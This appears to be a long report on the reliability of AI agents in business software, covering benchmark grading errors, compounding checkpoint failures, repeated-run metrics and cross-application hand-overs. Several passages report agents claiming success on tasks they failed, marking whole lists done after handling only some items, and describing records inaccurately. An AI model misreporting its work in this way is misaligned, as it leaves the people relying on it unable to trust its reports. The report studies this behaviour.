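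The rate of wrong verdicts is uncertain. Sampling error alone gives a range of 10% to 22%, and on the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one human group found 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other found 13.5%. The rate also varied by test. WebArena, which often compares an agent's answer with a fixed text, gave wrong verdicts on 21.7% of its sampled runs. WorkArena, which checks records and fields in ServiceNow, gave none in 24 runs, though with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

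If a fraction *e* of the failures were really successes, a strict score *S* should be corrected to *S* + *e*(1 − *S*). The correction is largest for low scores because they include more failures.

| Published strict score | If 10.7% of failures were successes | If 15.3% were |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (*SaaS-Bench*, best) | 14% | 19% |
| 20.6% (*OSWorld 2.0*, at launch) | 29% | 33% |
| 44.33% (*OSWorld 2.0*, December) | 50% | 53% |

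The middle column is fairer because nobody can complete a broken task. Using it would nearly quadruple the best *SaaS-Bench* score, but the agent would still fail six out of seven workflows.

The true correction for *SaaS-Bench* is probably much smaller. Dong and colleagues didn't audit it or *OSWorld 2.0*, and both benchmarks had their developers carry out the tasks and look for faulty checks. Many *SaaS-Bench* checks also query records, as WorkArena's do. Most importantly, the best agent's unfinished *SaaS-Bench* workflows earned only about 42% of the credit on average, and such a run would become a success only if every one of its failed checks were wrong.

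A single faulty check can fail a perfect run, and longer checklists make this more likely. If each of 27 checks independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, about 24% of perfect runs would fail. An example from *SaaS-Bench* suggests that this risk is real. Claude Opus 4.6 failed two checks while processing an expense claim across three applications. Shi and colleagues call only one of them a genuine error by the agent, so the run would apparently have failed even without that error.

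The audit sampled only failures, so it can't show how often tests pass work that is wrong. A full correction would also subtract these false passes, but their number is unknown. They matter little for a score of 3.8%, which can't fall by more than 3.8 points, but they could lower a score of 85.0% by much more. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence about their own AI judge. They had people mark 245 runs in which an agent took over a workflow that already contained a mistake. The people and the judge each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of these were the same. The judge passed seven runs that the people failed and failed seven that they passed. These runs were unusually hard, so the judge's error rate on them may not apply to the 85.0%.

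Dong and colleagues also classified the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Where the run went wrong | Runs | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 (39.3%) | repeating an action that had no effect (36) |
| Planning and following instructions | 43 (35.2%) | returning to the same failed plan (20), breaking a stated requirement (18) |
| Carrying out actions | 17 (13.9%) | choosing the wrong control or spot on the screen (9) |
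| Other or ambiguous | 14 (11.5%) | – |

One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A harness could detect many such loops without AI by checking for repeated actions and an unchanged screen.

These proportions may not hold for longer workflows. Only eight of the 122 runs failed because the agent stopped too early. On MyPCBench, however, stopping early was the most common of the five problems Jang and colleagues counted, accounting for 354 of 884 classified checkpoint failures. Another 323 occurred because the agent never opened an application the task required. The two AI reviewers in the audit agreed only moderately on causes, so small differences between the categories shouldn't carry much weight.

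### Whether all-or-nothing marking is fair

XLANG Lab argues in *OSWorld 2.0* that pass-or-fail marking is too coarse for long workflows because a near miss scores zero. The argument has some force for businesses too, since some checkpoints concern details that a colleague could fix in seconds, and a strict score penalizes an error in one of them as heavily as a payment to the wrong supplier.

Partial scores don't measure usefulness either. In the expense-claim run, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 80% of the marks. It approved the claim, entered the right amounts and recorded the payment, but it dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March. The check that included the date was worth two marks out of 20. A one-day error in mid-March might do no harm, but at the end of a month it could put the expense in the wrong accounting period. Entering the wrong payee could send the whole sum to a stranger and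 still lose the agent only a few marks. The weights reflect a test designer's view of the task and are a poor guide to what an error would cost a particular firm.

For work that nobody will check, the strict score is the right starting point, because any error goes straight into the firm's records. It can still overstate reliability, since it covers only the conditions the designers thought to test. *OSWorld 2.0* reports harmful side effects separately from completion, and in one example an agent successfully uploads a software project but includes a secret access key it should have removed.

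Partial scores are better for comparing agents that rarely finish a task, as on *SaaS-Bench*. They are also relevant when a person will complete the agent's drafts, if checking a draft takes less time than doing the work from scratch.

A buyer who plans to have people finish the agent's drafts should also ask how often the agent produces nothing usable. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (issuing one action at a time) both had partial scores of about 49% and strict scores of 13% to 14%. But GPT-5.5 earned no credit on 19% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 earned none on 31%, so a person would have to start from scratch more often with Opus 4.7.

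## From the reliability of a step to the reliability of a workflow

On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 earn about half the credit but complete fewer than one workflow in five, partly because small chances of error accumulate when every checkpoint has to pass.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a workflow has *N* checkpoints and the agent passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then passes all of them with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. Shi and colleagues give the example of 12 checkpoints at 95% each. Since 0.95<sup>12</sup> is about 0.54, the agent would complete about 54% of such workflows.

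| Chance of passing each checkpoint | 6 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 12% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 36% |
| 98% | 89% | 78% | 67% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The same formula gives the per-checkpoint reliability needed to reach a target completion rate. To complete 90% of 20-checkpoint workflows, an agent needs *p* = 0.9<sup>1/20</sup>, or about 99.5%, which allows only about one failure per 190 checkpoints.

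Strict scores can therefore climb steeply while the pass rate per checkpoint rises by only a few points. When errors are rare, *p<sup>N</sup>* is close to *e*<sup>−*N*(1−*p*)</sup>, so halving the error rate per checkpoint raises the completion rate to roughly its square root. Raising the pass rate per checkpoint from 95% to 97.5% over 20 checkpoints lifts completion from 36% to 60%. An agent that completes 4% of its workflows would reach about 20% by halving its error rate.

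The formula suits checkpoints better than single clicks. Claude Opus 4.7 takes about 175 steps on a *SaaS-Bench* workflow. If every step had to be right, 99% reliability per step would mean completing only 17% of the workflows. But an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it, and most such mistakes don't change the final records.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Shi and colleagues argue that pass rates well below 95% make near-zero completion inevitable, but actual results don't fit the formula that closely. Claude Opus 4.8 completed one in five workflows on *OSWorld 2.0*, with a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently at that rate, it would have completed about one in 11 million.

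One reason is that checkpoints tend to pass or fail together. In a *SaaS-Bench* workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a client as a person instead of a company. It failed the checkpoint for that record, which was worth one point out of 33. It also failed four other checkpoints, worth nine points in total, that required invoices, a payment and a balance under the company's name. The extra failures lowered the partial score but didn't affect completion, because the run had already failed. For a given average pass rate *p*, this dependence puts the completion rate above *p<sup>N</sup>*. If all the checkpoints always passed or failed together, the completion rate would equal *p*.

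The 99.5% target still holds no matter how the checkpoints depend on one another, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. With 20 checkpoints that each fail 0.5% of the time, that sum is 10%, so the agent completes at least 90% of the workflows.

Differences in difficulty between workflows also raise completion above the simple estimate. If an agent passes 99% of the checkpoints in half of a firm's workflows and 81% in the other half, the average is 90%, and the formula gives 28% completion over 12 checkpoints. But the agent would complete 89% of the easy workflows and 8% of the hard ones, or 48% overall.

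Repairs have the same effect if *p* counts mistakes as failures even when the agent later fixes them. An agent that errs on 5% of checkpoints but fixes half of those errors has an effective *p* of 97.5%, which raises its completion rate over 12 checkpoints from 54% to 74%. But benchmarks check the final state, so their pass rates already include successful repairs, and adjusting for repairs again would count them twice.

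However, an agent can do worse on the same steps when they belong to a longer task. Zhao (2026) showed this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, another small model, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

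Small models doing arithmetic are very different from agents using accounting software, so the effect may not be the same size there. But an agent may still do worse on the steps of a workflow when they are joined than when they are tested in short pieces, so multiplying the success rates of the pieces may overstate its reliability on the whole workflow.

*SaaS-Bench* offers weaker evidence of the same problem. All the models passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a structural limitation of current agents. But a missing customer record early on makes later invoices fail too, so the pass rate would decline even if the agent worked equally well throughout. Zhao's comparison avoids this difficulty because the opening steps it compares are identical.

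### Task length and the half-life account

Research on how success depends on task length uses a similar formula. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, estimated each agent's "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a task would take a human. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. This is *p<sup>N</sup>* with minutes in place of checkpoints. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour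 tasks. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, agents' 80% horizons would be about three times shorter than their 50% horizons, but METR found them four to six times shorter. Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that, for every model, the risk fell as the task went on.

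The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated horizon near 50% reliability, but a large effect at the higher reliability a business wants. With Hamilton's typical value, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. METR's curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. For an agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks, the 99% horizon would therefore be about six seconds with Hamilton's value or about two minutes with METR's curve. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

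The risk of failure may not actually fall during a task. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk but some harder than others, can produce the same kind of curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. In that case, the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be the ones that are easy for their length. Success rates by length can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can help. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Evidently, features of a task other than its length strongly affect the outcome, so a firm shouldn't assume that an agent can handle a workflow just because a clerk can do it in ten minutes.

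### Once, on average or every time

Researchers use three measures for repeated runs. If an agent completes a task with probability *q* on each independent run, they are as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | If *q* = 80% and *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one run succeeds | *q* | 80% |
| pass@k | at least one of *k* runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> | 99.2% |
| pass^k | all *k* runs succeed | *q<sup>k</sup>* | 51.2% |

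Published scores are mostly pass@1, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that they are too often based on a single run. For a task that an agent will do every week, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is closer to what the business needs to know.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that a benchmark's pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task k times in a row, has to be calculated for each task before averaging. If an agent always completes one workflow and completes another 33% of the time, its average pass@1 is 66.5%. Its average pass^20 is 50%, because it will complete the first workflow 20 times in a row but almost certainly won't do so with the second. Raising the average pass@1 to the 20th power would wrongly give 0.03%.

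### Failures cluster in particular workflows

The largest set of repeated runs on business work comes from Thinkingbox, a benchmark by Microsoft and university researchers. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 workflows in retail, travel booking, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. A typical request is to refund part of an order or give an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated user, must follow the company's written policy, and changes records through software commands, so the results don't measure the difficulty of working through a screen. A run passes only if the final records are exactly right, with no unwanted changes. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times.

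| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Completed in all 20 runs | Completed in some | Completed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 66.50% of runs but completes only 47.53% of workflows in all 20 runs (pass^20). The drop would be far larger if the agent were equally unreliable on every workflow. With a 66.5% chance of success on each, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%, and it would probably not have completed any of the 507 workflows every time. It would not have failed any of them every time either. In fact, it completed 241 workflows in all 20 runs and failed 106 in all 20. Those 106, about a fifth of the total, account for 62% of its failed runs.

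Most of the 106 workflows can be completed. Kimi-K3 failed 31 of them in every run, so it completed the other 75 at least once. When Opus 5 fails a workflow in every run, it may be misreading the same rule or skipping the same action each time, but the published counts don't show the cause.

Kimi-K3's problem is instead inconsistency. It can complete almost every workflow, but most of them succeed on some runs and fail on others. Its published pass^20 overstates its reliability because Li and colleagues raise each workflow's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a workflow with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 0.36. Kimi-K3 completed only 68 workflows (13.4%) every time. For Opus 5, the published figure exactly matches the 241 workflows it completed every time.

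These patterns matter more to a deployer than the averages. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are about one point apart on pass@1, yet Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many workflows. Excluding the workflows each model never completed would raise Opus 5's success rate from 66.5% to 84%, but Kimi-K3's only from 57% to 61%. A firm using Opus 5 could give it the workflows it completes repeatedly and keep the others, though 20 successes in 20 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

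The newest models show the same clustering. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day, with other AI models playing their colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort passed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% in all three. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been about 97% and 32%.

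### What changes from run to run

Agents that work through the screen are inconsistent too. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task of the original OSWorld. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and turning this off doesn't reliably fix the inconsistency between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did so, two small models became more consistent and a third became less so. Clearer instructions helped more. After the team rewrote each task to state what the test would check, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that interprets a vague request differently each time will sometimes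 guess wrong, and a firm can remove some of that variation by stating exactly what the finished record should contain.

Results on longer workflows can vary widely between runs. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a *SaaS-Bench* workflow about an employee's grievance, each time from the same starting state. Its partial scores were 0.00 (no checkpoints passed), 0.21 and 0.68. In the best run, it finished the work in the personnel system, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks, failing only the part that involved an events application. On the expense claim that Claude Opus 4.6 nearly completed, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

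Shi and colleagues trace the differences to early choices, such as which application to open first or how long to struggle with an unfamiliar form. An agent that spends 50 steps on the wrong approach may not have enough steps left to finish the task. This explanation fits the runs they describe, but they didn't test it by changing one choice at a time.

### Why a second attempt needs a judge

Taking the best of three runs raised the average partial scores of four models on *SaaS-Bench* by about 8 points. A firm can get this gain only if someone can tell which run was best. The benchmark's scoring program can identify the best run because it has the correct answers. A firm that picks one of the three runs at random will, on average, do no better than with a single run (pass@1).

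The way a run ends is little help in choosing which runs to check. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on Thinkingbox. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the software's last response also contained no error.

Asking another AI model to choose isn't a safe solution either. When Barres and colleagues had five models grade *CoworkerBench* runs without the tasks' checklists, four of them missed more than half of the failures. Suppose a judge approves half of all wrong results, and an agent that always fails a workflow retries it until the judge approves. The chance that a wrong result has been accepted is 50% after one attempt and 87.5% after three. Retrying does the most harm on the workflows where an agent like Opus 5 fails every time.

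Retries can work well when a reliable check shows whether a run failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents try again up to five times after the benchmark marked a run as failed. The share of tasks that Kimi K2.5 completed in all three repetitions rose from 35.7% to 49.6%, and to 63.4% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong.

For the Halden bill, a short program could reliably check the result by looking up the posted bill and comparing its amount and dates with the invoice and the agreed terms. Someone would also have to undo a failed attempt before the next one, or the accounts could end up with two bills. Without a reliable check, a second run gives the firm another result to inspect but no more reason to trust it than the first.

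## Carrying work from one application to another

Most business workflows include a hand-over, in which information from one application must be recorded correctly in another. Hand-over errors are easy to miss because each application enforces only its own rules. An accounting system, for example, accepts any well-formed bill, even if it doesn't match the customer records.

### What a hand-over requires

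Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, includes a sample task on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* that exposes an agent to most of the ways a hand-over can fail. A company has just closed its "Platform Deal" with Meridian Corp, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team, including the deal's value in dollars.

*Finding the source record* is already difficult, because the customer system also lists Platform Deals for Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The routing policy, which determines who gets the notice, is in an e-mail that the instruction doesn't mention. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the paper that introduced Zapier's test, reports that models often stop looking after a generic search fails, and that they also assume data is in the customer system when it is in a spreadsheet.

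*Understanding the record* means knowing which of its values still apply. The company's spreadsheets list two exchange rates and two size categories for Meridian, and only the newest rows are valid. By those rows, the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 and Meridian is an "Enterprise" account. Using the old rate would give $132,000, and using the old category would send the notice to the wrong team.

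*Matching* means working out which record in one application corresponds to which in another, and what kind of record it should be. Meridian has a critical support case open, so the support team needs the notice too. But the case is listed under Meridian's parent company, so an agent that checks only Meridian's own account will conclude that no case is open.

Agents make data-entry errors when they lose a copied value between windows or type into the wrong field. On *SaaS-Bench*, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 often misidentified fields in the dense forms of healthcare systems.

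*Confirming the entry* means checking that the application saved it. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on computers, phones and websites. One of the four most common kinds of error was an edit that looked right on screen but that the agent never saved or sent.

The last requirement is *updating every other place*. The Meridian notice has to reach two teams and must not reach three others. When a task involves a list, such as 12 e-mails or eight sales leads, models frequently process only some of the items but report the whole list as done. In one *OS-Omni* run, an agent making several travel bookings ended with five confirmed, but it had booked one twice and omitted another. In another run, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice.

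### A company entered as a person

The *SaaS-Bench* workflow in which Claude Opus 4.6 set up a client company as a person shows how far a single matching error can spread. The company is Arcturus Digital, and its contact person is Elena Vasquez. The agent has to record the company and a deal in the customer system Twenty, do the bookkeeping in BigCapital, and set up a celebration in Pretix, an event ticketing system. The bookkeeping includes two invoices, a payment and a journal entry, which all depend on a customer record for Arcturus Digital.

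Claude Opus 4.6 reached BigCapital's new-customer form at step 246. The form's required "display name" field determines whether the new customer is a company or an individual. For a company, the user should enter only the company's name and select it as the display name. The agent also entered Elena Vasquez's first and last names, then spent twelve steps struggling with the display-name list. When the list opened, it contained only two versions of her name. The agent picked one and saved the customer under that name, but noted that it had created the customer "Arcturus Digital".

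BigCapital had created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez, with Arcturus Digital stored only as her company. The agent attached both invoices, the payment and the journal entry to her. At step 311 it opened a report of customer balances. The report showed the expected $55,000 for "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)", so the agent recorded the bookkeeping as finished and went on to Pretix.

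The balance report added up the entries the agent had just made, so it could confirm their total but couldn't show that they were for the wrong customer. To catch the error, the agent would have had to open the customer record and compare it with the instruction.

The agent lost ten of the 33 points (30%) because of the error, though the check for the customer record was worth only one (3%). It lost another 15 for other reasons, such as leaving the deal marked as new instead of won and leaving out two follow-up tasks, and finished with eight. With the right customer record, it would have scored at most 55%.

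In a real firm, the damage might be easier to repair than the lost marks suggest, because all the entries point to one customer record and correcting that record might correct them all. Until someone noticed the error, though, the invoices would name a person as the customer, and a colleague who looked for the company and didn't find it might create a second record for the same customer.

Shi and colleagues compared nine models on this workflow. Six failed to create the company as a customer, but only three of those six entered a person instead.

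| Customer record in BigCapital | Models, with points out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Company, as required | Qwen 3.6 Plus (10), GPT-5.4 (7), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6) |
| Person | Claude Opus 4.6 (8), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5), DeepSeek V4 Pro (5) |
| Apparently none | Kimi K2.5 (3), Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (2), MiniMax M2.7 (0) |

The three models that chose the right customer still got invoice amounts, payment dates or the balance wrong, and two of them scored lower than Opus 4.6. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents need an explicit model of how each application represents ideas such as "client", and that current agents don't have one. The claim about current agents is too strong, since three models chose the right kind of record. However, the results can't show whether those models understood the difference.

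### Missing records and wrong values

In most failed checks on *SaaS-Bench*, a record, file or ticket that the task required was missing. Wrong values and statuses were less common. Shi and colleagues infer that the main weakness is planning and navigation, because agents often never attempt the required operation.

The Arcturus run casts doubt on part of that inference. Its checks reported the customer, the invoices and the payment as "not found", although the agent had created all of them under another name. A check that looks for invoices under Arcturus Digital fails in the same way whether the invoices are missing or attached to the wrong customer. Some of the records counted as missing must therefore reflect matching errors or their consequences, and the published breakdown doesn't separate them.

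Both kinds of error are hard to spot by reviewing an agent's output. Each of the Arcturus invoices would look normal on its own, and a missing record would not appear at all. A reviewer has to start from a list of the records that should exist and look up each one.

### Whether crossing applications is itself the problem

Average scores on *SaaS-Bench* fall as workflows involve more applications, at least up to three. They also fall from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on the longest, and from 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27% on those with 18 or more. But Shi and colleagues point out that tasks with more applications also tend to be longer and have more checkpoints, so the scores don't isolate the effect of crossing applications.

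This is harder still because only seven of the 106 tasks use a single application, which leaves very few to compare the others with. Another difficulty is that task length is measured by the number of steps Opus 4.6 took, so a task can count as long partly because the agent struggled with it.

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of working across applications. It tests agents on 181 tasks in Windows programs such as Excel, Word and Thunderbird. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, completed 20.4%. The paper's summary gives this result as under 21% on multi-application tasks, but the 20.4% also covers single-application tasks and some deliberately impossible ones. The detailed percentages correspond to 14 of 39 single-application tasks (36%) and 21 of 130 feasible multi-application tasks (16%).

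The multi-application tasks were longer, so the team compared two groups that each needed a minimum of about 11 actions on average. Agents completed 46% of the single-application tasks but only 14% of the tasks that crossed applications in a fixed sequence. Partial scores were also lower for the second group, at 35% compared with 66%. Step limits can't explain the gap, since agents had 25 steps for the tasks that crossed applications and 15 for the others. The paper concludes that switching between applications and keeping track of their state are the main bottlenecks.

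The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 13 and seven tasks, so the true gap could be much smaller. In half to two-thirds of the runs on multi-application tasks, the first failure came at the first or second checkpoint, when the agent often had little to carry over yet. The case studies include trouble opening Chinese files as well as trouble transferring information. The models date from late 2025, and two of the five completed almost nothing even within a single application.

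*OS-Omni*, published in November 2026, has results for much newer models. Twelve of its 300 tasks cross between devices. In these, the agent prepares a file on an Android phone, moves it to a Windows or Ubuntu computer, uses it to build a document there and sends the results back to the phone. It works from screenshots alone, with the phone shown in a window on the computer's screen. The middle column below is a simple average of the single-device scores on the three systems.

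| | Windows, Ubuntu and Android tasks | Cross-device workflows |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the tasks | 75% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 83.3% (10 of 12) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 58.3% (7 of 12) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 50.0% (6 of 12) |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did about 20 points worse when the work crossed devices, while Opus 5.5 did slightly better and matched the human score. These differences are very uncertain because there were only 12 workflows, each worth 8.3 points. Ten successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Still, the best current agents can complete long handovers between different systems, which is strong evidence against the idea that crossing applications is a fixed barrier.

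*OS-Omni* has 53 cross-application workflows, apparently including the 12 that cross devices. Shen and colleagues say these workflows are harder than single-application tasks because agents often complete a plausible intermediate action but leave out a calendar entry or a follow-up message. Their main results give scores by platform, so they don't show how much harder the workflows are.

### The same work without a screen

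AutomationBench tests how agents coordinate applications through APIs instead of by clicking. The agent has one tool for searching the documentation of about 500 API commands in 47 simulated applications, and another for sending the commands. A program then checks the final records, and every check has to pass.

In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks.

| Model | AutomationBench, by API | *SaaS-Bench*, by browser |
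|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 3.8% |

The tasks are different, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much clicking adds to the failure rate. But these models failed at least nine tasks in ten without a screen, so perfect clicking alone would not have made them reliable. The agents also reported success in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

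Shepard and Salimans also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. It completed 97% of them, compared with 1.5% of the regular tasks, so it could use the API. Finding the right commands was a modest part of the problem. When the models received only the tools each task needed, Haiku's score rose from 1.5% to 3.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 9.6% to 14.3%.

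Hints made a far greater difference. For each task, the team wrote a sheet that listed the commands and gave clues about what to enter, but not the values themselves. With these hints, even small models such as Haiku scored roughly 80% to 100%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what to look up, where to find it and which rule applied. People who knew the solution wrote the hints, so the hints removed much of the judgement the tasks normally require.

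The low scores don't represent ordinary office work, because Zapier deliberately made the tasks harder. It used AI models to generate them from patterns in its customers' workflows, then added similar names, irrelevant data and overriding rules that its experiments had shown to confuse current models. A company with tidy records would have fewer of these difficulties.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran 657 of Zapier's private tasks and published the results in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (July 2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, although the harness passed about 18% of its tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a partial score, the share of objectives completed without violating a guardrail, which is a condition that holds at the start and must stay true, such as "the wrong team has received no notice". Without the penalty for violations,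 Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives, so a good part of its shortfall came from violating guardrails.

By the end of November, Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page with a score of 79.3%, having completed about 94% of the objectives before the penalty. The strict scores Zapier publishes were still much lower in early December.

| Type of work | Best strict score | Model |
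|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Human resources | 43.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

No single model can average more than about 58% across these six types of work, so even the best agent fails at least four tasks in ten. Zapier has revised the test since April, so some of the rise from 9.9% may come from corrections to the tasks, but most of it is probably real progress in coordination. How types of work compare can also change quickly. In July agents completed about a third of the finance objectives, compared with about 60% in support and operations, but finance now has a higher best score than support.

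Coordination therefore accounts for a large part of the failures on work like this. Working through the screen adds more, but nobody has measured how many on the same tasks. The two problems also interact. In the Arcturus run, the agent made a coordination error by confusing a company with its contact person, and the form made this easy to do because it hid the choice in a display-name field. An API would more likely have required the agent to specify the customer's type.

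A firm that replaces a screen-based agent with an API connection should expect fewer misclicks and unsaved forms, but the new agent can still confuse similar names, use outdated rows and fail to send notices. The results with hints suggest that a firm could improve either kind of agent more cheaply by writing down where each fact is kept, what kind of record to create and who needs to be told. For Arcturus Digital, one added line could specify that the company is the customer and Elena Vasquez is only its contact.

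## Keeping track of what has been done and what has changed

To finish the Halden bill, an agent has to keep track of its *instructions*, including constraints such as using the agreed payment terms. It also has to keep track of its *progress*, so that it doesn't enter the same bill twice, and of the current *state* of the applications, such as whether the bill is posted or still a draft.

What an agent has done is easy to confuse with the current state of the software. The agent's record of earlier steps may include a click on "Post", but the accounting system may have kept the bill as a draft, or a colleague may have changed it since. *Beyond Memory* (2026) argues similarly that methods for condensing an agent's history, however good, produce a record of past evidence rather than an estimate of the current state.

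### What the screen leaves out

The screen shows only a page or two of what the applications hold, and even that may be out of date. A supplier's record open in another tab may still show the payment terms as they were when the page loaded. A form can look the same before and after the agent saves it.

Some of the agent's progress never appears on the screen either. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen team, gives three examples: how many steps the agent has left, whether it has saved its work, and whether it has already tried the same failing action. The team's harness therefore tracks the actions used, the edits in each window since the last save shortcut, and repeated identical failures. It warns the model when one of these matters, and eventually blocks an action that keeps failing in the same way. Detecting saves by shortcut suits desktop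 documents, but a web-based accounting form that saves through a button would need a different signal.

### What each kind of memory loses

On a long run, the harness has to select what to keep in the model's context. Suppose the agent reads Halden's 45-day payment terms at step 10 and reaches the due date field at step 60. The form already contains the usual 30 days, so if the 45-day terms are no longer in context, the agent will see nothing wrong.

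| What the harness keeps | What the agent has at step 60 | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A sliding window of recent screenshots | The last few screens, all from the accounting system | The 45 days, unless the agent also wrote the number down |
| Notes or a to-do list | "Halden: 45 days", if the agent noted it | Anything that seemed unimportant at step 10, and any later change to the terms |
| A summary of earlier steps | "Checked Halden's terms, opened a new bill" | Exact values and conditions, such as the date from which the 45 days run |
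| The full history | The screen from step 10, among dozens of others | Nothing, but the model may overlook it, and every step costs more |

Most harnesses combine these methods. The openJiuwen harness keeps the three latest screenshots, so an agent moving between two windows can still see both. It replaces each older screenshot with a note that the screen may have changed since. It keeps facts about the whole task at the start of the context. Before every call to the model, it repeats a short briefing at the end of the context.

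Developers call summarising the history "compaction", and *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in recent agent frameworks. Harnesses do it well before the context is full. Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. A long run may be compacted many times, and *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary becomes the working memory for the agent's later actions. If one summary omits the 45 days, they will be missing from the next one too unless the agent looks them up again.

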